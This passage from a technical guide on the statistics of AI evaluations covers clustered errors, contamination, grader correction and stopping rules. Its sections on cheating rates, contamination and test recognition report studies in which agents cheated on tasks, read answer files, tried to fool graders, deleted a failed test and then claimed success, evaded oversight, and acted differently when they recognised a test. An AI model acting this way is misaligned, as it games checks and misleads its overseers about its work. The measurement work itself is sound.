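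The integrals are manageable because they are nested. Each task has a one-dimensional integral given the family effect, and each family has one integral over that effect. Nguyen and Fithian evaluated the integrals by quadrature and fitted the model by maximum likelihood. A profile interval from this model would account for differences between tasks of the same length and would not need MCAP.

Their curve predicted left-out results better than the standard one. Difficulty rises steadily with log task length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where the curve is nearly flat, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small error in ability also becomes a large error in the horizon wherever the curve is flat.

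The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single human completion times lie within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of 4. For the correction in the table, METR adds more noise to the lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to no noise. METR calls the result very uncertain.

A likelihood could treat each task's true length as another latent variable. Independent errors in the lengths seem to widen the intervals only a little. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including the uncertainty in human times widened them by 14%. A systematic error matters far more, because if the people METR timed were all faster or slower than typical by the usual difference between individuals, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, and neither more tasks nor more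 computing would reveal the error.

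## Questions and runs that are not independent draws

The formulas for average scores assume that the questions, and the runs on each question, are independent draws, so they have no term for errors that all tasks share.

Real evaluations break these assumptions in several ways. Some violations change the variance of the score, so the interval has the wrong width. Others bias the score, which puts the interval in the wrong place. Others change the target, so the score measures something other than what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator can often estimate the right variance from the data at hand, but correcting a bias or a wrong target usually takes outside information.

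### Grouped questions

Many suites contain groups of related questions. A reading test has several questions about each passage, and a multilingual test repeats each problem in several languages. A model that misreads a passage tends to fail several questions about it, so ten questions on one passage give less information about generalized accuracy than ten questions on ten passages.

The correct standard error follows from the variance of an average. If sᵢ is the average grade on question i, then

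Var(score) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ)

For independent questions, only the N terms with i = j remain, and they give the usual formula. If the groups are independent but the questions within a group are not, the terms for pairs in the same group remain too. Miller estimates each of these covariances by dᵢdⱼ, where dᵢ is sᵢ minus the overall score. Within a group, these products add up to the square of the group's total deviation, so the clustered standard error is

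SE² = (1/N²) × sum over groups of (total of dᵢ in the group)²

Suppose a model passes both questions on passage A and fails both on passage B. The score is 0.5, the deviations from it total 1 for passage A and −1 for passage B, and the clustered standard error is √(2/16) = 0.35. Ignoring the groups gives √(1/16) = 0.25. But if the model had passed one question on each passage, both totals would be zero and so would the standard error, even though four questions can't determine the score exactly. The formula is reliable only when there are many groups.

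If questions come in groups of equal size m, and questions in the same group have correlation r, grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r. The runs on a single question also form a group. In the example with 200 questions and four runs each, two runs of the same question have correlation 1/3, so the variance doubles and the standard error rises from the pooled value of 1.77 points to the correct 2.5.

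Miller calculated both standard errors, in points, from the results of Anthropic models on three suites.

| Suite | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

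A ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H loses little precision because it has only three or four questions per passage and they are nearly independent. The formula for equal groups gives an r of about 0.09 for RACE-H, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.54 for DROP. Miller expects the published intervals for the Llama 3 models on reading tests to be too narrow because questions about the same passage are correlated.

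Grouping changes only the variance, and only for generalized accuracy, since the standard error for benchmark accuracy depends on run noise alone.

### A cheating rate from 25 scenarios

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate for each of the 20 models is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 it stood at 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant of a scenario gets five runs. (With exactly five runs per scenario, every rate would be a multiple of 0.8 points. Since 1.1% is not, some scenarios must have a different number, presumably because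 they come in several variants.)

If the rate is meant to describe how an agent behaves in similar situations generally, the sample size is 25, the number of scenarios, no matter how many runs each one gets. The table shows two ways an agent could cheat in 5 of 125 runs, with five runs per scenario and standard errors in percentage points.

| Where the agent cheated | Rate | Standard error, all runs pooled | Standard error, by scenario |
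|---|---|---|---|
| One run in each of five scenarios | 4.0% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| All five runs of one scenario | 4.0% | 1.8 | 4.0 |

Pooling the runs gives the same rate in both cases, although the second rate depends entirely on whether the suite includes one particular scenario. For Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate is 4.1%, Faisal gives an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. This is about as wide as the interval would be in the first case, so the published data are consistent with cheating spread over several scenarios.

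Scenarios in the same environment may also resemble one another. The evaluator should then group them by environment, but a clustered standard error from 11 groups is uncertain by about 22%, so a 95% interval should extend 2.23 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96.

Large differences can still be established despite these problems. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. Even if it cheated either always or never in each scenario, which would make the standard error as large as possible, the interval from 25 scenarios would start above 40%. The 0.3-point difference between the two OpenAI models is far too small to establish. An agent with a low rate may also cheat in situations that the suite missed. If one situation in ten always led an agent to cheat, the probability that 25 randomly drawn scenarios included none of them would be 0.9²⁵, or 7%.

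A scenario's wording can have a large effect on a model's behavior, as a test described in Hoang (2026), *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, shows. The instructions told OpenAI's Astra that the test was of its own ability to play chess, and a chess engine was available on the computer. Astra used the engine in all 20 games. When Hoang linked the words "your own ability" to a definition that asked for the model's own thinking, Astra used the engine in none of five games. Run noise can't explain the difference, because at the 95% level the first result rules out rates below about 86% and the second rules out rates above about 45%.

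All runs of each version gave the same result, so the estimated run variance was zero. An evaluator who had tested only one version would have reported a rate of 100% or 0% with apparent certainty. Hoang also doubts that the first result was cheating, since a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. The wording therefore affects what is being measured as well as how the model behaves.

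### Chosen questions

Clustered standard errors still assume that someone drew the groups at random, which is rare. Test writers collect questions that are easy to grade, drop those that every model solves, or take the most recent ones, as Zhou and colleagues did with LeetCode. A random draw would need a sampling frame, which is a list of the whole population, and nobody has one for "programming problems" or "situations in which an agent might cheat". Miller's super-population is a hypothetical substitute for such a list.

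An evaluator can still work out how much the missing part could matter. Suppose that a share π of the target population is of a kind the suite does not contain, that the suite represents the rest fairly, and that accuracy on the rest is μ. Accuracy on the missing part could be anything from 0 to 1, so accuracy on the whole population lies between

(1 − π)μ and (1 − π)μ + π

For π = 0.1 and μ = 0.6, this range is 0.54 to 0.64, no matter how many runs the evaluator makes. It is as wide as a 95% interval with a standard error of about 2.5 points, which was the sampling error for 200 questions and four runs. The two uncertainties combine, so if the 95% interval for μ runs from 0.55 to 0.65, the range for the whole population is 0.495 to 0.685.

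For the difference between two models, the range is twice as wide, because one might pass all the missing questions and the other none. A model must lead by more than π/(1 − π), or 11 points for π = 0.1, before the evaluator can be sure it is better overall.

These extremes are usually implausible. If accuracy on the missing part is within 20 points of μ, the range for one model narrows to between 0.58 and 0.62. But both that assumption and the value of π have to come from knowledge of the subject, because the suite contains no data on either.

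Selecting questions by difficulty changes the target in another way. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) look for questions that separate weaker models from stronger ones. They ranked six models by performance, sampled 20 answers per question from each, and measured where in the ranking the pass rate rises. For 62% of the questions in PopQA, a suite with short text answers, the fitted pass rate did not rise from the weakest Qwen3 model to the strongest. Choosing questions by these pass-rate profiles improved on the best competing method by an average of 18%, on a measure of how well the test separates models.

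Changing a test so that it ranks models better can greatly change a model's average score. If a model always solves 60% of the questions and solves each of the others half the time, its expected score is 80%. If the evaluator drops the questions the model always solves, its expected score falls to 50%, which is correct for the population of remaining questions but not for the original one.

Filtering can also bias a comparison. Suppose an evaluator runs model A once on each candidate question and keeps only the questions A fails. If A's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average on the remaining questions is 33% instead of 50%. Model B is equally able, but its success probabilities have a correlation of only 0.5 with A's. If the relationship is linear, B's average falls only to about 42%. New runs on the filtered suite would then show B eight points ahead of an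 equally good model, and more runs would make this false lead look more certain.

### Random samples from a defined pool

These problems disappear if the target is a pool that the evaluator can list. For instance, an evaluator who can't run a whole suite can draw a random subset of it. The randomness then comes from the evaluator's draw, so the interval does not depend on how the questions got into the pool. Statisticians call this design-based inference.

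For a fixed set of results, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, give the standard error of a score from k of the N questions as

√((N − k)/(k(N − 1))) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the results over the whole pool. For a pool of 2,000 pass-or-fail results and a score of 60%, the standard error is 3.3 points with 200 questions, 1.1 with 1,000 and zero with all 2,000. It reaches zero because the target is the score on this pool and not on a wider population.

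Models tested on the same subset tend to fail the same questions, so they share part of the error. If every pair of models has correlation ρ, averaging the scores of M models multiplies the standard error by √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M). With ρ = 0.5 and 200 questions, the standard error falls from 3.3 points for one model to 2.4 for the average of 20, and adding more models cannot bring it below 2.3. A subset that happens to be easy therefore raises scores across the leaderboard. The differences between models are affected less, as in any paired comparison.

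Ling and colleagues reduce this error by drawing many random subsets and keeping the one on which a few cheap models' scores are closest to their scores on a larger pool. On ten agent benchmarks, with 10% of the tasks, the average error fell from 5.5 to 4.8 points. The formula above does not give the standard error of a subset chosen this way, because the subsets are not all equally likely to be chosen.

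Questions can have unequal chances of selection as long as the evaluator knows those chances. The Horvitz–Thompson method weights each sampled question by one over its probability of selection. Suppose a pool has 100 hard and 900 easy questions, and the evaluator draws 50 of each. Each hard question then has weight 2 and each easy question has weight 18. If the model passes 20 hard and 45 easy questions, its unweighted score is 65%, but the estimate for the pool is (20 × 2 + 45 × 18)/1,000 = 85%.

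*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) uses these weights in a test of money-laundering detection. Its larger evaluation set represents about a million synthetic transactions, of which 0.12% are illicit. The set includes all 1,251 illicit transactions and a sample of twice as many legitimate ones, in which those likely to cause false alarms had a higher chance of selection. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged transactions that are illicit) and recall (the share of illicit transactions that are flagged).

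A classifier that flags every transaction has an F1 of 50.0% on the sample but 0.246% on the full test. With weights, seven language models, each given two kinds of prompt, scored between 0.230% and 0.253%, practically the same as flagging everything. Without weights, they scored between 40.7% and 50.6%, which could be mistaken for moderate skill.

Nitarach and colleagues also checked the intervals, using conventional classifiers whose full-test results they knew. Over 500 samples for each configuration, nominal 95% intervals contained the full-test F1 at least 99.6% of the time. Known selection probabilities make an interval valid, but with the released number of transactions, the intervals from their sampling method were still 27 to 55 points wide on average. The guarantee covers only the pool of synthetic transactions and does not extend to those of a real bank.

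### Contamination

Contamination means that a model can answer a question correctly without the ability being tested. The question may have been in its training data, or the model may find the solution during the test. Gray Swan keeps the items in its private suite secret so that they stay out of training data.

If a model has memorized 20 of the 200 questions in the earlier example and now always passes them, its expected score rises from 50% to 55%. The standard error for benchmark accuracy falls from 1.44 to 1.37 points because memorized questions have no run noise. The score is still an unbiased estimate of benchmark accuracy, since the model does pass the 200 questions 55% of the time on average. But it overestimates accuracy on new questions by five points, and its interval does not account for this bias.

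Agents with internet access can contaminate an evaluation while it runs. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 frontier models 23 offensive cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With the baseline prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but only 26.1% without cheating. All but one of the models cheated. They searched for published solutions and read files in the test system that contained the answers.

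The honest pass rate is 26.1% if none of the cheated passes would have been passes without cheating, and 41.5% if all of them would have been. The true rate is presumably in between, because some models may have cheated on tasks they could have solved. Cheating also distorts the ranking, because it raised some models' pass rates more than others', in some cases by as much as a factor of five.

Telling the models not to cheat only partly worked. Kouremetis's measure of their tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which threatened automatic failure. Eight models still got some passes by cheating. Some prompts increased cheating in four models. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test system. An evaluator who tells models not to cheat therefore still has to read the transcripts.

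Audits by government evaluators have found the same behavior. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search the transcripts of its own agent evaluations and found that agents had copied solutions from elsewhere and tried to fool the grader. UK AISI also uses an automated monitor and treats its detected rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. An evaluator who knows what share of cheating runs the monitor misses can correct the detected rate. If a monitor catches 80% of cheating runs and never flags a run without cheating, a detected rate of 10% implies a true rate of 12.5%. But the 80% is itself an estimate from known examples, and subtler cheating may be harder to catch.

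### Comparisons that share a model

An evaluator who has tested 20 models can compare 190 pairs. These comparisons are not independent, because each model's score is used in 19 of them. An unusual score for one model affects all 19.

In *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, Huang (2026) studied a leaderboard with 134 entries, each the result of one agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Of the 8,911 pairs of entries, 15.9% had scores within five points of each other. This figure is exact for these entries and results, so it needs no interval. A claim about future entries requires treating the 134 entries as random draws. An interval for that claim is 1.5 percentage points wide if it treats the pairs as independent. Four methods that account for pairs that share an entry gave widths of 3.6 to 4.3 percentage points, or 2.35 to 2.86 times as much.

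The reason is that information grows with the number of entries, not the number of pairs. For an entry x, let g(x) be the probability that it nearly ties with a random other entry, minus the average of that probability. With M entries, the variance of the observed share of near ties is approximately

4 Var(g)/M

The calculation that treats the pairs as independent instead divides by the number of pairs, about M²/2, so its interval shrinks much too fast as entries are added.

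Huang demonstrated this on a case with a known answer. Each entry is one of two types, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and the target is the probability that two entries have the same type, which is 68%. With 160 entries, the formula gives a standard error of 3.8 points, but treating the 12,720 pairs as independent gives 0.4 points. Nominal 95% intervals that treat the pairs as independent contained the target 30.7% of the time with 40 entries and 15.7% with 160. Methods that account for shared entries had coverage of 92.8% to 94.0%. When Huang replaced the pairs that shared entries with independent pairs, the simple interval had its nominal coverage of 95%.

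The right interval width on SWE-bench depends on what the evaluator treats as random. Resampling the tasks gives an interval 2.1 points wide, and resampling the 12 software repositories they come from gives 2.4. Resampling the leaderboard entries gives 4.3, and resampling entries and repositories together gives 4.8. None of these intervals reliably describes future submissions, because the entries are not a random sample. Many entries also share an underlying model, but 43 of the 134 lack the reliable labels needed to group them by model.

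Repeated models also change what is being measured. On another leaderboard, Terminal-Bench, 43 entries used 22 differently named models, and 16.7% of all pairs of entries were within five points of each other. After Huang excluded pairs with the same model name and gave each pair of names equal weight, the share was 11.9%. Both shares are exact, but only the first gives a model more weight for having more entries.

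### Runs that share a disturbance

Runs on the same question can be dependent too. The provider may change how it serves the model, an overloaded server may cut off long answers, or a fault in the test environment may break the same step in every run. Suppose that such a disturbance raises or lowers all the success probabilities in one session by a random amount with standard deviation ω. Then, for benchmark accuracy,

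Var(score) = μ_w/(NR) + ω²

Adding questions or runs within the session does not reduce the second term. In the example with 200 questions and four runs each, an ω of one point would raise the standard error from 1.44 to √(1.44² + 1²) = 1.75 points. One point is only an illustration, and the real value will differ between providers and test systems.

The scatter between runs in one session does not reflect ω, because the same disturbance affects every run. A random seed shared across a likelihood profile hides simulation error in the same way. An evaluator can instead spread the four runs over four days. If the disturbances are independent, ω² in the formula becomes ω²/4, and the standard error falls to 1.52 points. The differences between days also give a rough estimate of ω.

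Caching causes a more extreme form of dependence. If a provider stores the answer to a prompt and returns it whenever it receives the same prompt, four runs contain only one random draw. The true standard error is 2.89 points, but the estimated run variance is zero because all four answers agree. An evaluator should check for identical long answers before trusting a small run variance.

All runs also share the same prompt and test environment. Hu and colleagues state the usual assumption that repeated answers are independent given the model, the question and a protocol that fixes the prompt, the settings and the grading rules. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) examines the effect of varying the protocol, using over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The agents often coped well with technical faults such as timeouts, but could fail when an instruction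 was reworded without changing its meaning. Prompt wording may therefore be a larger source of shared error than the infrastructure, and an evaluator can measure this error only by testing several wordings.

Agents that see each other's work are also dependent. METR reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another during an evaluation had communicated. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how much such contact can affect behavior, using six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

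Dependence of this kind can greatly reduce the information in a large sample. If the results of any two agents in a network had a correlation of 0.1 (an assumed value, not one of Vaid's results), the network's 256 agents would provide only as much information as 256/(1 + 255 × 0.1), or about ten, independent agents. A million agents with the same correlation would also be equivalent to about ten. The evaluator should treat each network as one observation and run several networks.

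Contact between agents also changes the quantity being estimated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty shared record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A rate measured on agents in contact with each other does not apply to agents that work alone, even if the interval correctly allows for the dependence.

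### Tests that the model recognizes

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently from how it would in real use. Suppose it recognizes a share a of the test runs, cheats at rate r in those and at rate u in the others, and behaves in real use as it does in the tests it fails to recognize. The measured rate is

m = ar + (1 − a)u

while the evaluator wants to know u. If the model recognizes 75% of the tests and cheats in 2% of those but in 10% of the others, the measured rate is 4%. More runs give a more precise estimate of 4%, although the rate in real use is 10%.

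If the evaluator knows only m and a, u can be anywhere from zero to m/(1 − a), which is 16% here. The calculation has the same form as the one for questions missing from a suite, except that the part of interest is now the unrecognized runs. Sorting the runs by whether the model mentions a test would narrow the range only if the model mentioned a test whenever it recognized one. The two groups of runs might also differ in other ways. For example, the more realistic scenarios might give less opportunity to cheat.

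Records of real use avoid the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of evading oversight and of misrepresenting success each occurred in about 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

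Each rate would have a standard error of only about 0.15 points if the sessions were independent, but sessions from the same user or project probably resemble one another, like questions about the same reading passage. The sessions also came from a public data set and from Transluce's own work, so they are not a random sample of all use.

The gap between these rates and Gray Swan's does not measure the effect of test recognition, because the tasks, the mix of models and the definitions of misconduct all differ. To isolate that effect, an evaluator would have to give the same agents the same tasks with and without signs of a test.

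## Building and checking an interval in an audit

Suppose a developer reports that a model scored 50% on a suite of 200 questions, and an auditor wants to know how far to rely on that figure. The procedure below puts the methods for average scores in the order an auditor would use them:

1. State the target: benchmark accuracy, generalized accuracy or both.
2. Obtain the grade of every run on every question, including runs that ended without an answer.
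3. Run a pilot with two or three runs per question.
4. Estimate the run variance μ_w and the question variance σ_b² from the pilot.
5. Choose the number of runs R, and use the same R for every question.
6. Complete the runs and compute the interval for the stated target.
7. Simulate many evaluations from the fitted values, and count how often the interval contains the true value.
8. List separately the errors that the interval does not include.

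The auditor chooses the target first because the same data give different intervals for different targets. In the earlier example with 200 questions, four runs of each and success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 95% interval extends 2.8 points to each side for benchmark accuracy and 4.9 points for generalized accuracy. An auditor who chooses the target after seeing the scores can pick whichever interval suits the conclusion they want.

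Dropping missing runs can change the score. If 5% of runs time out and the developer leaves them out instead of counting them as failures, a score of 50% becomes 52.6%. In the LeetCode study, five requests to GPT-4.1 on one hard problem returned nothing. Zhou and colleagues reported that they removed that problem for every model, which changed no model's pass rate by more than 0.72 points.

A short pilot is usually enough to estimate the ratio 1 + μ_w/σ_b². Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to predict the ratio on the other half, and were off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average. With all five runs, the error was still 0.16 because the two halves contain different problems.

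If the auditor can add questions, the cost rule for average scores determines R. With the variances in the example, four runs per question are optimal when a new question costs eight times as much as a run. An auditor who has to use the developer's questions instead chooses R to reach the desired precision. In the example, reducing the standard error for benchmark accuracy to one point takes nine runs per question.

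### Does the developer's score replicate?

If the developer and the auditor each run the same 200 questions four times, with the same model, prompts, settings and grader, only run noise should separate their scores. Each score has a standard error of 1.44 points, so the difference has a standard error of √2 × 1.44 = 2.04 points. In 95% of such replications, the two scores will be within 1.96 × 2.04 = 4.0 points of each other, so a larger gap needs an explanation other than run noise.

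The developer does not have to publish question-level results for this test. If the two sets of runs come from the same process, they have the same run variance, so the auditor can use their own estimate of it for both.

An auditor who used the 2.5-point standard error for generalized accuracy would accept any gap up to 6.9 points. This threshold allows for variation from drawing new questions, but the audit reused the same ones. The table shows how often each threshold would flag a real discrepancy.

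| Real discrepancy | Flagged at 4.0 points | Flagged at 6.9 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 3 points | 31% | 3% |
| 5 points | 69% | 17% |
| 8 points | 97% | 70% |

Even with the right threshold, an audit misses many discrepancies of 3 points. To detect one 80% of the time, each party would need 15 runs per question. If only the auditor adds runs, the noise in the developer's score remains, and the threshold can't fall below 2.8 points.

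A gap above the threshold does not show who is right, because the provider may have served a different version of the model or the two parties may have used different prompts. The developer may also have repeated the whole evaluation and published the best result. The best of five such scores is on average 1.7 points too high. If each party's session also has its own random disturbance of one point, the threshold should rise from 4.0 to 4.9 points.

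Question-level results help find the cause. Suppose 20 of the 200 questions never work in the auditor's test environment, so the model always fails them. The score then drops by about 5 points, which the test on total scores would miss almost a third of the time. But the model will have passed about four questions in all four of the developer's runs and failed them in all four of the auditor's, compared with the 0.3 questions expected by chance alone.

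Official guidance recommends a weaker version of this test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to compare their results with developer-reported scores and investigate "substantial discrepancies", but it sets no threshold for these. It suggests making the comparison on an exploratory set of, say, two to five questions. With five questions like those in the example and four runs each, the result could differ from the developer's overall score by up to 31 points by chance. A check this small can reveal a broken set-up, but not a discrepancy of 5 points.

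A score that replicates can still be misleading. If the model has memorized part of the suite, the developer and the auditor will get the same inflated result.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The variances so far assume that every grade is correct. Even a program that grades code by running tests can be unreliable. About 7% of the LeetCode runs exceeded the time limit, and identical code can pass on one submission and exceed the limit on the next. Such random errors become part of the run variance, so the interval allows for them. But if a judge regularly accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the score is biased, and more runs do not remove the bias.

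Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct this bias with a formula from 1978 that estimates how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The judge's sensitivity q₁ is the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and its specificity q₀ is the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. If a share θ of the answers is correct, the judge's expected pass rate is

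p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The auditor estimates q₁ and q₀ on a calibration set of answers that people have also graded. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 1,000 answers. In the calibration set, it accepts 180 of 200 correct answers and rejects 160 of 200 incorrect ones, so q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.80. The corrected rate is 0.50/0.70 = 0.714.

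For the variance, small errors in the three estimates change θ by

Δθ = (Δp + (1 − θ)Δq₀ − θΔq₁)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The estimates come from separate data, so their variances add:

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct calibration answers. In the example, the terms in the square brackets are 0.000210, 0.000065 and 0.000230. The standard error is √(0.000505/0.49) = 0.032, or 3.2 points. The usual formula for the uncorrected pass rate gives 1.4 points.

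(The first term assumes 1,000 independent answers. With several runs per question, the auditor should replace it with the squared standard error of the observed score for the chosen target.)

The correction moved the estimate by only 1.4 points because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel at this accuracy. The same judge would overstate a weaker model's score, passing 41% of all answers if only 30% were correct.

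Even with an unlimited number of judged answers, the standard error would be 2.5 points, because extra judged answers don't improve the estimates of the judge's error rates. If people instead graded 400 randomly chosen answers from the test, the same number as in the calibration set, the standard error would be 2.3 points without any judge. Lee and colleagues work out when using a judge gives a smaller standard error than human grading alone. If the judge in the example had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, the standard error would be 2.1 points, slightly smaller than with human grading. A calibration set may also be worth building if the auditor can reuse it for several models.

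Lee and colleagues also choose how many correct and incorrect answers to include. They start with about ten of each, estimate the error rates and then add more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. In the example, the best division of 400 cases is about 260 correct and 140 incorrect, but it lowers the standard error only from 3.2 to 3.1 points. For small samples, they add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count before computing the interval. This changes the example's interval from 65.1%–77.7% to 65.3%–78.1%.

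The International Network suggests a different correction, prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, it adds the average difference between human and judge grades on a sample to the judge's pass rate. Lee and colleagues show that this method can be biased when the sample differs from the test. In the example, half of the calibration answers are correct by design and the judge passes 55% of them, so the correction would be −5 points and the estimate would be 65.0% instead of 71.4%. A random sample of the test answers would avoid this error.

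The 1978 formula requires the judge's error rates to be the same on the calibration set and on the test. If more persuasive wrong answers from the model under test lower the judge's specificity to 0.70, a pass rate of 70% means that 66.7% of the answers are correct. The calibration set should therefore contain answers from the model under test.

Judges also affect the replication test. If both parties use the judge from the example, a real 5-point gap in accuracy appears as a 3.5-point gap in pass rates, because the expected pass rate changes by only 0.7 points for each point of accuracy. If they use different judges, the judges alone can create a gap. When half of the answers are correct, a judge with a specificity of 0.80 gives an expected pass rate 5 points higher than a judge with the same sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90. An auditor who has the developer's outputs can regrade them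 with their own judge to separate differences in grading from differences in the answers.

### Small suites and the coverage check

A 95% interval built by multiplying the standard error by 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normal. Evaluation suites are often too small for this approximation, partly because expert questions are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a collection of 510 labeled contracts that cost about $2 million. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, these nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

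They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N) of p, so it uses the variance at each candidate p instead of the variance at the observed score. The table compares the Wilson interval with the usual interval for 20 questions, each run once.

| Passes | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
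|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 76.9% to 103.1% | 69.9% to 97.2% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |

The Bayesian interval for 20 passes, with all accuracies equally likely beforehand, runs from 83.9% to 99.9%.

The coverage check in step 7 would reveal the problem with the usual interval. Ionides and colleagues recommend simulating at a fitted parameter value, which here is an accuracy of 0.9 after 18 passes. At that accuracy, the usual interval contains 0.9 whenever between 14 and 19 of the 20 questions pass, which happens 87.6% of the time. The Wilson interval contains it whenever at least 16 pass, or 95.7% of the time. Since the true accuracy may not be 0.9, the auditor should also try nearby values. At 0.8, the coverage is 92.1% for the usual interval and 95.6% for Wilson's.

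With repeated runs, the auditor also has to simulate the success probabilities, for example by drawing them from a beta distribution with the estimated mean μ and variance σ_b². Its parameters α and β add up to μ(1 − μ)/σ_b² − 1, and α is μ times that sum. For the suite of 200 questions, this gives α = β = 1, the uniform distribution assumed there. The auditor then simulates R runs per question, computes the interval and repeats the process. For generalized accuracy, each repetition draws new success probabilities, and the interval should contain μ. For benchmark accuracy, the auditor keeps the same set of probabilities throughout, and the interval should contain their average.

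With ten thousand repetitions, the estimated coverage has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The repetitions need no further runs of the model, so the check is quick, whereas for the HIV profile it would have taken years. However, the check depends on the fitted distribution. When most questions always pass or always fail, as in the LeetCode data, α and β are both far below 1, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the fit is then sensitive.

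The Wilson interval also needs adjusting when there are several runs per question, because the pooled runs are not independent. One approximation is to replace N with an effective sample size, p(1 − p)/SE². In the example with 200 questions, this is 0.25/0.025² = 400 for generalized accuracy, so the 800 runs are equivalent to 400 questions with one run each. If every run passes, the estimated SE is zero and the formula fails, so the cautious choice is to use the number of questions as the effective sample size.

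Intervals are harder to build when the questions are grouped. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on clustered standard errors also had poor coverage when there were few data. They prefer a Bayesian model in which each group has its own accuracy.

### Stopping when the result looks good enough

An interval with 95% coverage for a fixed number of runs may lose that coverage if the auditor decides when to stop based on the results. Suppose an auditor compares two equally good models on 100 questions, then adds 100 more at a time until the difference is significant or the total reaches 500. Testing up to five times at the 5% level, the auditor will find a significant difference about 14% of the time. Setting the threshold for significance at 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 for every test would bring the rate back to 5%.

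Stopping when the interval is narrow enough is less harmful. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) proposes such a rule for software engineering tests. The evaluator starts with a minimum number of runs, then adds one at a time until the interval reaches a target width or the token budget runs out. The rule saves money on stable models but tends to stop when the runs happen to agree.

For example, suppose the scores of complete runs through a suite are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the evaluator wants an interval of ±0.9 points. If the standard deviation were known, this would take 19 runs. An evaluator who estimates it and checks the interval from the fifth run onward has about a 3% chance of stopping at the fifth run. When that happens, the interval contains the true mean only 69% of the time. A minimum of 15 runs would keep coverage at about 92% or more, whenever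 the evaluator stops.

For pass-or-fail grades, Ortin uses the Wilson interval. The usual interval has zero width if the first runs all pass, so the rule would stop as soon as it reached the minimum number of runs. With a success probability of 0.9 and a minimum of 20 runs, this would happen 12% of the time.

Rerunning only the failures is also a stopping rule, and a much worse one. If an evaluator repeats each failed run once and counts a pass on either attempt, the resulting score is pass@2, which would be 67% instead of 50% in the example with 200 questions. A technical fault can justify a rerun, but the evaluator also has to check the passing runs for the same fault.

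The simplest protection is to choose R after the pilot and not change it. Under preregistration, which the International Network describes as best practice, evaluators approve the experiments and a draft report before they begin work with the model. A preregistered plan can include the target, the rule for choosing R and the treatment of failed runs.

### What official guidance asks for

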